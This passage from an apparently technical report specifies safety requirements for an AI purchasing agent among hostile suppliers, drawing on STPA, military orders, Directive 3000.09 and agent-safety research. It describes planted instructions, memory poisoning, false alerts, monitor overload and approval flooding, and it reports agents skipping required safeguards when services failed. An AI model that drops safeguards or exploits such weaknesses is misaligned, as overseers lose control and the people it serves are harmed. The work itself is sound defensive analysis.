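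Suppose the user enters "STD treatment appointment" for noon tomorrow, when they already have a meeting with a colleague, Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., the user agrees, and the agent's email to Bob reveals the medical appointment. No attacker is involved, and each tool works correctly.

The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people at a meeting value timely news, so another loss is a delay in hearing about changes. From these losses, Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements:

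- Notification emails include only the essential details of an event: its time, location, title and description. They leave out private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it.
- Whenever the agent updates an event, it promptly notifies everyone else attending.

A language model can try to follow these instructions, but a program can't check words like "private" and "promptly" until somebody defines them. The researchers therefore refine each requirement into a formal rule:

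- All details of an event are private to non-attendees, and anything derived from private information is at least as private. The user may explicitly confirm privacy labels. An email must not contain anything that its recipient isn't entitled to see.
- Each update must be directly followed by one email to every attendee.

The privacy rule restricts *information flow*, meaning where data may travel. The notification rule restricts the order of actions, which engineers can express in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. The formal privacy rule is a little stricter than the original requirement because Bob may not learn anything about an event he isn't attending, even a haircut. However, the program no longer has to determine which details are embarrassing.

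Doshi and colleagues sort the possible flows of data and sequences of actions into four tiers:

- The *blocklist* contains those that the program always refuses, such as private data going into an email.
- The *mustlist* contains those that it requires, such as an email to each attendee after an update.
- The *allowlist* contains those that it permits without asking, such as the first notification to each attendee.
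- *Confirmation* covers ambiguous or high-stakes cases, such as a request to include private information, which go to the user.

The system should ask the user only when a real loss is possible, because people who receive too many warnings stop paying attention to them. At the hospital, the blocklist should include payments to unconfirmed accounts, and the finance officer must confirm any change of account details.

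The tiers can conflict. One cautious policy mentioned in the paper would block all emails after the agent has listed the calendar's events. But if the agent has to list the events to find a clash, it could not send the notification that the mustlist requires. Somebody has to check for such conflicts before the rules take effect.

The rules also depend on knowing which data are private and which tools can send data outside. Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, so that each tool must carry labels stating what it can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is verified. A label can also be "unsure", in which case the program asks the user. A dishonest supplier could label its tool's unverified output as verified. The researchers expect labels on in-house tools to be reliable, but say that an open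 market would need further safeguards, such as certification.

To test the idea, the team modelled the tools, messages and rules in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searches every possible sequence of steps, up to a fixed limit, for one that breaks a rule. Without the rules, it quickly found sequences in which private data reached an outside email. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still do its job of creating an event, moving it and notifying the participants.

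However, the check covers a simplified model and would miss a leak that takes more steps than the limit. The program that would intercept a real agent's tool calls was still only planned. Doshi and colleagues also confine their proposal to agents with a narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose assistant. The hospital's agent has a narrow enough task for the proposal to apply.

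### Frontier models and learned controllers

Analysts can also apply STPA to the organisations that develop and run the most capable AI models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that the method identified technical, human and organisational causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. The analysis need not take a great deal of staff time. The paper cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found a set of defects. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

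The method is less helpful for analysing the inside of a trained model. An analyst can examine a conventional controller's decision rules to find out why it gave a command, but Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, point out that a neural network has no separate rules to inspect, and that checking every combination of situation and action quickly becomes impractical. They studied a delivery drone that had learned to fly by trial and error. They divided its mission into navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing, and tested each phase under disturbances such as wind and faulty sensors. They use the hazards they find to guide further training, but acknowledge that this can't provide a formal guarantee.

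The hospital faces the same difficulty with its agent's language model. It can avoid much of this difficulty by assuming that the model might propose any payment and applying the constraints to the payments themselves.

### Ranking risks when somebody is choosing them

An analysis like this can produce more scenarios than the hospital can address at once, so somebody has to rank them. The US military's standard tool for this is a risk matrix. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and probability. Severity is rated catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible, and probability ranges from "frequent" down to "eliminated". The two ratings together determine whether a risk is high, serious, medium or low.

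Gregorian and Yoo (2021), in *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, interviewed people who manage such risks. Some praised the matrix because everyone understands it and it directs senior officials to the largest dangers. The interviews also showed that the probability ratings can be entirely subjective. When a new component has no reliability data, managers have to make up an estimate. Leveson and Thomas raise the more basic objection that a probability makes sense for events that follow some random pattern, as the wear of a metal part roughly does, but software and people don't behave that way.

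An attacker makes the problem worse by choosing what happens. As with the British bank's cash cards, a clean record may only mean that nobody has tried an attack. If no supplier's message has diverted one of the hospital's payments in five years, an assessor might reasonably rate the event "improbable" when nobody has yet attempted it.

An attacker can also wait for bad outside conditions, which in an accident would coincide with a hazard only by chance. In the drone exercise, one attack on Red's list was to strike while the drones' sensors were already degraded.

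Combining probabilities is equally risky. If two independent checks each miss one random error in 100, only one error in 10,000 gets past both. But an attacker will look for a message that defeats both checks. And if the hospital strengthens one defence, the attacker may target another, so lowering one probability in the matrix can raise another. The standard's definitions don't cover such cases, because the Department of Defense defines a mishap in terms of unintentional harm, and theft by a hostile supplier is intentional.

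Gregorian and Yoo propose keeping the matrix but replacing probability with the effectiveness of the measures against each hazard or scenario. They distinguish between removing a danger through design, detecting it and responding, and relying on training and procedures. A payment program that cannot pay an unconfirmed account is a design measure. An alert that lets the finance officer recall a payment is detection with a response. An instruction telling the agent to be careful is closest to a procedure and is the weakest of the three.

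The advantage of this approach is that the hospital can examine its own defences but not a thief's plans. It still requires judgement. A measure that catches typing errors may do nothing against somebody who has studied it, so the assessor has to rate each measure against a stated attacker model. Gregorian and Yoo demonstrated their matrix on a hypothetical military aircraft, which does not show that it ranks attacks well.

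For software, *MIL-STD-882E* combines severity with a "software control category", which reflects how much autonomy and authority the software has. The result determines how thoroughly engineers must analyse and test it. By this measure, an agent that pays suppliers on its own needs closer scrutiny than one that drafts payments for a person to approve, regardless of how likely anyone thinks an attack is.

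The hospital could also leave probability out and rank scenarios only by the losses they lead to. STPA makes this easy because analysts can trace every scenario back to a loss. But then every route to a patient's death would rank equally, including far-fetched ones. The attacker model can narrow the list. The hospital assumes that nobody can forge messages from the finance officer, so scenarios that require a forgery can wait. They become urgent if somebody steals the officer's password.

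## How military orders, rules of engagement and directives state requirements

Armed forces write requirements for people who will carry them out under attack, often with no way to ask what the writer meant. Military doctrine, the body of principles that armed forces plan and train by, contains several forms of instruction. Some specify an action in advance, while others state only its purpose and let the people carrying them out choose the action.

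### The parts of an order

A *mission statement* sets out who will do what, when, where and why. "Second Company seizes the bridge by 06:00 so that the brigade can cross the river" contains a task, seizing the bridge, and a purpose, getting the brigade across. Anyone can check at 06:00 whether the company holds the bridge. The purpose becomes important when the task stops making sense. If the enemy has blown up the bridge, the company can look for a ford where the brigade can cross instead.

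The *commander's intent* does the same for a whole operation. In a few sentences, the commander describes the operation's purpose and the situation that should exist when it ends.

Planners then identify the order's *specified tasks*, which it states, and its *implied tasks*, which it doesn't state but the force must do to succeed. An order to attack a town across a river implies crossing the river. Officers who have trained together for years can leave many tasks implied. The hospital can't assume that its purchasing agent will infer these tasks as the pharmacist would, so its specification should list them too.

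A *constraint* limits the choice of means. In US joint planning, a constraint is something a force must do, and a *restraint* is something it must not do. The US Army calls both constraints. The two joint terms resemble the mustlist and blocklist that Doshi and colleagues drew up for software.

*Rules of engagement* state when, where, against whom and how a force may use its weapons. A *mission-essential task* is something a unit must be able to do to accomplish its mission. Trainers set conditions for the task, such as darkness or enemy jamming, and a standard the unit must meet under those conditions.

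The purchasing agent could receive instructions in each of these forms:

| Form | The purchasing agent's version | Left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Mission statement | Buy 200 vials of an antibiotic by Friday so that intensive care doesn't run out | Which supplier to use and what price to accept |
| Commander's intent | Wards have the drugs they need, and only genuine suppliers get paid | Nearly all the means, including a change of task |
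| Implied task | Make sure that somebody can receive a refrigerated delivery | Whether the order implies the task at all |
| Constraint | Pay no more than 5,000 euros per order | Very little, once "order" has a definition |
| Rule of engagement | Stop dealing with a supplier that is trying to deceive the hospital | Whether the supplier is trying to deceive |
| Mission-essential task | Handle a change of account while the finance officer is away and a supplier is lying. Pay no unconfirmed account, and settle genuine changes within two working days | How to do it |

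The mission-essential task is most like a test because it specifies the opposition as well as the required result. If a standard doesn't specify conditions, an agent could meet it by succeeding only when unopposed.

### Why intent must survive lost communications

Enemies jam radios, and plans go out of date as soon as the enemy reacts. If a force needs permission for every change, the enemy can paralyse it by cutting its communications. US Army doctrine therefore expects subordinates to understand the intent of the commander two levels above them. A lieutenant who loses contact with the captain still knows what the colonel wants and can choose a new way to achieve it.

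Subordinates can change their task to serve the commander's intent, but they must still follow constraints and rules of engagement. AI agents need the same limit, because an attacker will use an agent's purpose to argue for breaking a rule. A supplier's agent might tell a hospital's agent that its usual bank account is frozen, and that it will ship antibiotics for a dying patient only if the hospital pays into another account today. This appeals to the purpose the hospital gave its agent. The specification can let the agent serve that purpose by using a different supplier, or a substitute drug that the pharmacist has approved, but should never let it pay an unconfirmed account.

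### A rule of engagement as a test

Suppose a navy has the following rule: a patrol ship may fire at the engine of a small boat that comes close, ignores warnings and shows hostile intent. A programmer might turn it into five conditions:

1. Two separate sensors place the boat within 500 metres of the ship.
2. The ship's log shows a radio warning and a light signal, both sent at least 60 seconds ago.
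3. Since the later warning, the boat has neither slowed below 5 knots nor turned away by more than 30 degrees.
4. The captain gave permission to fire at engines within the past ten minutes and has not withdrawn it.
5. The boat shows hostile intent.

A machine can test the first four against recorded data, although they capture less than the original wording. For instance, the log shows that the ship sent a warning, but not that anyone on the boat understood it.

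The fifth condition is harder to treat this way. The US military's standing rules of engagement define hostile intent as the threat of imminent use of force, and add that "imminent" need not mean immediate. Anyone applying the rule therefore has to judge what somebody plans to do, at a time the rule doesn't specify. A *hostile act*, such as shots already fired, is much easier to establish from a record.

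The programmer could substitute something measurable, such as a speed above 20 knots on a course straight towards the ship. But a frightened fisherman with a broken radio might meet that test, and an attacker who learns any fixed test can avoid meeting it, in this case by approaching at 19 knots with nets on deck.

One solution is to treat the four measurable conditions as necessary but not sufficient. The program blocks the gun unless all four hold, and an officer must then judge intent before authorising a shot. That judgement takes time, which a ship under missile attack doesn't have. Defence against missiles is easier to automate partly because the target is an object already on its way, so nobody has to judge a crew's intent.

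### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. Under the directive, a weapon counts as autonomous if, after somebody switches it on, it can choose its own targets and attack them with no more input from a person. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons or unarmed vehicles.

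The directive requires testing to provide enough confidence that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This is a short attacker model in which the attacker adapts but can use only tricks that an actual opponent could manage. The directive doesn't list the countermeasures that testers must try. Its definition of "failure" does include jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber-attacks and infiltration of the supply chain, so a weapon that chases a decoy has failed even if every part of it worked.

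The same definition guards against a system that satisfies every prohibition by doing nothing. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a period and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. A machine can test this rule once someone supplies the time limit and the geographic boundary.

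Here the policy gives a machine less freedom than doctrine gives a soldier. Soldiers who find their bridge destroyed look for a ford, but a weapon that can't finish as intended must stop or ask. If the enemy is jamming the radio, the weapon can only stop. Stopping is often the less harmful choice for a weapon, but this is less often true for a purchasing agent, so a hospital that borrows the rule should give its agent a second way to reach the people it must ask.

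Operators must also have clear feedback on what the weapon is doing and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Designers must protect the system against tampering and follow the safety standard MIL-STD-882E. Whenever the software changes, testers must check that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that protect ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks, provided they target equipment and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

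An approved weapon needs a new review if its software, mission, surroundings or targets change substantially. It also needs one if the expected countermeasures change substantially, even if the weapon's purpose stays the same, so the approval depends on the attacker model. The hospital could likewise review its purchasing agent again whenever suppliers start using a new kind of attack.

The directive contains almost no numbers. Instead, it makes particular officials, including the under secretary for research and engineering, responsible for writing concrete, testable requirements.

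### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that this phrase has no formal or agreed definition. The vagueness is deliberate. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which a weapon operates. American representatives again declined to accept fixed thresholds at UN talks in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

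A policy that covers both missile defences and armed drones probably can't set one threshold for all of them, but a phrase this loose lets even the people who apply it disagree about what it requires. In 2021 a US colonel who worked on defences against drones said the policy required a human to authorise each engagement. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called this wrong. The 2012 version was then in force, but the misunderstanding has persisted under its 2023 replacement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that in June 2026 a Pentagon official cited the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text contains no such requirement. It defines weapons that act without further human input and sets out how officials may approve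 them.

Other Pentagon rules are more precise. An instruction on software development that took effect in September 2026 requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Two auditors would agree on whether an approval exists, though it doesn't prove that the reviewer was paying attention. A specification for a particular weapon could similarly define "appropriate judgment" by stating who must approve the target, what that person must have seen, how long they must have had to look, and how soon the approval expires.

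### The 2026 revision and the dispute over thresholds

On 5 June 2026, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum seeks faster adoption of AI and systems that respect the chain of command. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never before had a fixed schedule for revision.

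The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update or what it changed. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes plans in December for a new headquarters for drones and other unmanned systems but does not mention a revised directive. This is weak evidence either way, because the article is about how the command is organised.

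The memorandum's definitions suggest what a revision might emphasise. *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which is compatible with intervening only after something has gone wrong. *Robustness* is the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Because this definition doesn't mention an opponent, a revision that relied on it alone would lose the requirement about adaptive adversaries. But the memorandum separately requires that no adversary or company be able to disable or secretly modify an AI system on which US forces depend.

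Critics fear that the Pentagon is lowering safety thresholds that some already considered too low. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Critics now also say that officials are removing restraints that went beyond the law. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Pentagon policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with coercive measures. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that taking humans out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war.

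Some military AI projects also fall short of existing guidance. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements didn't align with the Pentagon's six principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The survey covered a small share of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, and the principles come from a nonbinding memo.

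The Pentagon says that its forces comply with the law, that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) summarises a November 2026 working paper in which the US argues that humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, that appropriate autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians, and that governments could adopt and update non-binding rules faster than a treaty. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the previous update of the directive, told NOTUS that he wasn't especially worried about a revision because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons.

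The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The law of war prohibits attacks on civilians, but it doesn't set how often a target-recognition program may be wrong or how many decoys it must resist in testing, so compliance with the law can't replace a technical threshold. The critics have shown that some projects neglect guidance and that officials want fewer restrictions from vendors, but not that the Pentagon has lowered the directive's own testing requirements. Nobody can judge that without the revised text.

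### How old information may be

A correct rule can produce a terrible result if it is applied to outdated facts. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, the United States struck a girls' school in the town of Minab that its records labelled as a military facility. NOTUS attributes the error to reportedly outdated data, but the causes remain in dispute. Press reports also blame ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while the software company Palantir, whose system helped with targeting, denies that there is evidence against its product. Whatever the full explanation, a rule such as "strike only military facilities" offers no protection unless it also states how recently someone must have verified the building's use.

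Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of enemy tanks, based on reconnaissance that is only 20 minutes old. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. The directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of one model. It doesn't settle whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, which would mean choosing targets that no person had selected.

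A specification can deal with this by giving each kind of fact a maximum age and stating what the system does when a fact exceeds it. The age should count from the last time somebody observed the fact, because a database entry copied this morning may rest on a photograph taken ten years ago. The limit depends on how fast the fact can change. A tank's position may be useless after minutes, while a building can keep the same use for decades and then change it in a week. The purchasing agent might accept a stock count for four hours and a quotation until its expiry date, but check for a spending freeze immediately before every payment. Opponents can hold back updates as well as forge them, so the agent shouldn't take silence as confirmation that nothing has changed.

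### Coalitions

States that fight together usually keep full command of their own troops and give the coalition's commander a narrower authority, typically to assign them tasks within an agreed mission. Many attach *caveats*, national restrictions on what their troops may do. In Afghanistan, some NATO members barred their troops from operating at night or from leaving their assigned region. Each country can appoint an officer, known as the red card holder, who may refuse a task on its behalf.

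Suppose drones from two allied countries guard the same convoy. One country permits its drones to fire at a vehicle that shows hostile intent, and the other permits it only after a hostile act. The safe way to combine the rules is to let a drone fire only if both the coalition's rules and its own country's rules allow it. A program can apply that test once each country has stated its rules precisely enough.

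Combining prohibitions in this way can leave a task that no force is permitted to carry out. If the only drone in range belongs to the stricter country, it can't fire on a threatening truck as it approaches, even though the coalition's plan assumed that somebody would stop the truck. Planners should check that at least one available force is both able and permitted to carry out each essential task. They can't do so reliably if a government keeps its caveats secret or changes them during the operation. Countries may also use the same term, such as "hostile intent", but train their soldiers to look for different signs of it.

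A treaty on autonomous weapons could further divide coalition partners. Edwards reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement, while the United States objects that a treaty would create separate legal regimes for the countries that ratified it. An ally bound by such a treaty might refuse to pass target data to an American weapon that the ally itself could not lawfully use. The coalition's commander could then give the task to another contingent, change the plan or ask the ally's government to reconsider, but could not order the ally to share the data.

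## Choosing the functions that must keep working under attack

An attack can prevent an agent from doing some of its normal work. The agent may have to cut off a supplier, stop relying on its own memory or work without the person who approves its payments. The specification should name in advance the functions that must continue and how well they must work, because decisions made during an attack will be rushed.

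### What the mission can't do without

*Survivable Network Analysis Method* (Mead, Ellison and colleagues, 2000) calls a system survivable if it can fulfil its mission in time despite attacks, failures or accidents. Individual computers and programs can fail as long as the system still fulfils its mission. *Essential services* are the functions that must continue in hostile conditions, and the standard for them can depend on those conditions. A financial system that shuts down for 12 hours during a hurricane, keeps its data intact and then resumes has reasonably done its job, but the same shutdown on an ordinary day would be a failure.

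The method has four steps, which the hospital could apply to its purchasing agent:

1. Describe the mission and the system. Wards must have the drugs they need, and only genuine suppliers may be paid.
2. Choose the essential services and trace which parts of the system each one uses. An urgent order for an antibiotic uses the pharmacist's message, the stock count, the agent's language model and memory, the list of approved accounts and the link to the bank.
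3. Choose some likely intrusions and trace them in the same way. An instruction planted in a quotation reaches the language model and perhaps its memory, but not the account list, which only the finance officer can change.
4. Find the *softspots*, the parts that are both essential and open to compromise. Here they are the language model and its memory. For each one, ask how the system will resist an intrusion, recognise it and recover from it.

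Programmers shouldn't choose the essential services alone. In *Mission Aware*, Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues (2017) bring commanders, operators and users together to state the mission and the outcomes they can't accept before looking for weak components. At the hospital, a ward nurse may know better than anyone in purchasing which drugs can't wait until Monday.

The purchasing agent can suspend price comparisons and routine restocking for a while. But Mead and colleagues warn that less essential services become more critical the longer they are unavailable. The hospital can go a day without ordering gloves but not a month, so every suspended function needs a deadline for restoring it.

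*Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems*, volume 2 of Special Publication 800-160 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets four goals for systems under attack: anticipate, withstand, recover and adapt. It assumes that the attacker will get in and stay for a long time. A system should be able to withstand an attack that nobody has detected, so the hospital's everyday rules must work even when a supplier on its list is hostile. NIST divides the goals into eight objectives, two of which can conflict: continuing essential functions and limiting damage. Cutting off a suspect supplier limits the damage, but that supplier may be the only source of a drug.

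### Eight functions for an agent among hostile parties

A later note from the Software Engineering Institute (2003) separates the requirements for essential services from the requirements for resistance, recognition and recovery. The hospital's essential service is a supply of urgent drugs, and another organisation's would be something else. The functions that protect the service vary much less. A reasonable minimum for an AI agent has eight:

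| Function | An attack on it | A standard for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Check who is speaking | A supplier writes as if it were the finance officer | No instruction takes effect until the agent has verified its sender |
| Keep its assigned objective | Hidden text in a quotation gives the agent a new task | It never pursues the attacker's task in 400 test attacks, and it completes at least 95% of the genuine orders |
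| Keep a sound picture of the facts | A supplier invents a shortage to provoke panic buying | No order relies on a stock count over four hours old or on one supplier's word about a shortage |
| Stay within its limits | An attacker disables the service that checks accounts | No payment exceeds a limit or goes to an unconfirmed account, even while a check is down |
| Protect what it was told in confidence | A supplier asks how much stock is left, or what a rival charges | It reveals neither in 400 attempts |
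| Be stoppable | A message keeps the agent repeating the same steps | No payment starts more than 10 seconds after an authorised stop |
| Leave a record | An attacker persuades the agent to delete its log | An auditor can trace 100 randomly chosen payments, and every refused one, to the messages behind them |
| Recover to a known state | A false fact enters the agent's memory and is copied into its backups | It returns to service within 24 hours, without the false fact and without repeating a payment |

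Each function is on the list because an attacker who defeats it can do serious damage while the others still work. An agent that verifies every sender can still be diverted from its task, and one that keeps to its task can still buy the wrong things if it believes in a shortage that doesn't exist. Confidentiality needs particular care because recovery can't undo a leak, such as a supplier learning that the hospital is down to its last box. The record matters partly because without it nobody can tell which of the agent's memories to discard. Price comparison isn't on the list because losing it for a week costs only money.

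*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes how ordinary inputs, such as documents or support tickets, can make an agent repeat tool calls or retries indefinitely. It notes that step limits and timeouts may be missing or cover only part of the loop. A stop control should therefore work from outside the agent, without waiting for the agent to finish a step.

The table sets two kinds of standard because some functions rely on ordinary software and others on the language model. Ordinary software can check every payment against a limit, so the hospital can demand that no payment ever exceeds it. Resistance to planted instructions depends on the language model, so the hospital has to test it and specify how many tests are enough. *SiLR* (2026), which presents a method for screening agents' actions, reports no successful attacks in 60 trials, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches 6%. By the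 same formula, about 380 trials without a failure would lower the upper end to 1%, which is why the table asks for 400. Even then, the result covers only attacks like the ones tested. The hospital should also repeat the tests after every update because, as Mirto and colleagues point out, an agent's behaviour can drift as its memory, software and surroundings change.

### Stopping or carrying on

A *fail-stop* system halts when it detects a fault. A *fail-operational* system keeps its essential functions going, perhaps at a lower level. A train can usually fail safely by braking, but an aircraft in flight can't. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI agents: a customer-support assistant may keep giving limited answers, while a safety-critical controller may halt.

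The purchasing agent needs both designs, for different functions. If it can't check an account, it should stop that payment, since most suppliers can wait a day for their money. But it shouldn't stop supplying insulin because it can't check an account.

An agent that keeps working under attack may drop a protection to finish its task. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, gave agents tasks that required a safeguard, such as scanning a report before uploading it, and then made services fail. When the safeguard failed, the agents went on without it in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9 of 247 when the faults were random. No message had told them to skip it. In 39 of those 50 cases the agent still completed its task, so anyone who checked only the outcome would have seen a success.

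Ma and colleagues therefore attach the protection to the action and let the agent change its route. For example, an agent that must copy a file before altering it may use any copying tool, as long as it makes the copy first. Their system checks this condition immediately before the action takes effect. In a separate experiment, agents broke a protection 97 times without the system and never in the 576 runs scheduled with it. Some models also completed more tasks when helped to find a safe alternative than when simply blocked. If no safe route remains, Ma and colleagues consider it correct for the agent to stop. At the hospital, the rule against paying unconfirmed accounts therefore still holds when the checking service is down.

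Stopping can also do harm, especially when many agents stop at once. In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that they may proceed. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. Waiting for an answer may have been sensible for any one car, but so many asked at once that replies were delayed. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other drivers to swerve. Stopped taxis also blocked one another. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for an operator that treats each car separately.

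### How an attacker can use the safe stop

Nobody attacked Waymo, but an attacker could deliberately try to cause the same two effects: agents stopping and the people they ask being overwhelmed. The Red team in the drone exercise proposed both.

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, showed in simulation that false safety alerts could make robots halt. The robots' models were taking warnings seriously, as their designers intended. Instructions to be more sceptical reduced the effect on some models, but they also weakened the response to real hazards, and some robots that no longer halted wasted time acknowledging the alerts. Steinberg and Gal conclude that rewording the instructions won't solve the problem and that designers should stop feeding unverified alerts straight into the model that chooses the robot's actions.

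Attackers can also target the safety monitor. *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows that they can overload a model that checks an agent's actions. It proposes *bounded availability*, a standard that requires the monitor to return its verdict within set limits on time and computing. The hospital still has to decide what happens to a payment when the verdict is late. Letting it through means the attacker has bypassed the monitor, while blocking it means the attacker has stopped the agent.

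People who approve agents' actions get tired, and an attacker can hide one bad request among many harmless ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and Perplexity call approval fatigue a core weakness. Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. Using several agents multiplies the reviewers' workload, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers may have stopped scrutinising requests long before a failure reveals it.

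Asking a reviewer about every action can therefore make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests pile up, and the system was safest when it sent only some of its actions for review. That result depends on the assumption that reviewers tire, and the simulation doesn't show how quickly real ones do. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) also assumes a rate of fatigue. In its simulation, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the agent asked about everything and in 62% when it asked about nothing, so too little review is also dangerous.

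### Making the stop harder to misuse

A system can have several modes between normal service and a complete halt, so that a false alarm is less disruptive. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeHarness*, criticise defences that can only pass or block an action. Their system has five levels of tool access, and it moves an agent down when it detects an attack and back up after a run of safe actions. The whole system cut successful attacks by about 42% on average compared with no protection, though that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the graded levels. Because promotion is automatic, a patient attacker can regain access by behaving well for a while. A hospital that expects suppliers to wait weeks for this should have a person approve the return to normal service.

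Evidence for a restriction should come from sources that no single attacker could control at once. Steinberg and Gal found that models tended to treat different alerts as confirming one another, even though the same attacker had supplied them all. At the hospital, a suspicious message should count only against the supplier whose verified connection carried it, so that a dishonest supplier can't shut out a competitor by impersonating it. A restriction on the whole agent should require stronger evidence, such as a mismatch between the agent's records and the bank's. Waiting for stronger evidence delays the response to some real attacks, so the hospital should let weak evidence trigger small restrictions immediately.

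Every restriction also needs a time limit, after which a person must review it. The restriction should stay in force until that review, because an attacker could otherwise wait for it to lapse. An approval request that nobody answers should go to a deputy and expire unapproved if the deputy doesn't answer either.

Finally, the hospital should reserve capacity for emergencies. During the San Francisco power cut, city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The city's transportation authority, the SFCTA, reports that Waymo told a hearing the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed the hotline. A separate emergency line therefore needs its own staff. To reduce the number of requests, Waymo can now tell the whole fleet about an outage, so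 that cars needn't ask about each dark signal, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. An instruction that removes a human check from every car at once needs strong protection, because it would be valuable to an attacker.

The purchasing agent might send the finance officer at most ten approval requests a day and reserve three for urgent drugs. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested such limits, including one pending request at a time and a lockout after repeated refusals. The limits reduced the success rate of flooding from 100% to between 45% and 60% for most designs, but much still depends on the reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends measures that work even when a reviewer's attention fades, such as breaks, rotation, audits and planted test requests.

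The hospital can reserve money in the same way. If the agent keeps 10,000 of its 50,000 euros for urgent drugs, a supplier that talks it into a series of plausible routine orders can't leave a ward without antibiotics.

### The hospital's three modes

The agent's usual spending limits apply in every mode.

| Mode | When it applies | What the agent may still buy | How fast it must recover |
|---|---|---|---|
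| Normal | No warning is active, though a supplier may be hostile without anyone knowing | Anything the pharmacist orders, from all 12 suppliers, with 10,000 euros kept for urgent drugs | If an urgent delivery fails, the agent reorders elsewhere within an hour |
| Suspicious | Somebody has tried to deceive the agent, or one of its checks has stopped working | Drugs on the pharmacist's essential list, from suppliers not under suspicion, at up to 20% above the last price. Anything else needs a person's approval | A person reviews the evidence within four hours. Normal service returns within one working day, without the suspect supplier if necessary |
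| Isolated | Somebody may have altered the agent's software, memory or records, or an authorised person has ordered a stop | The language model buys nothing. A simple separate program repeats essential orders that staff approved in advance, and staff place other urgent orders by telephone | The fallback starts within 30 minutes. The agent returns within 24 hours, in suspicious mode |

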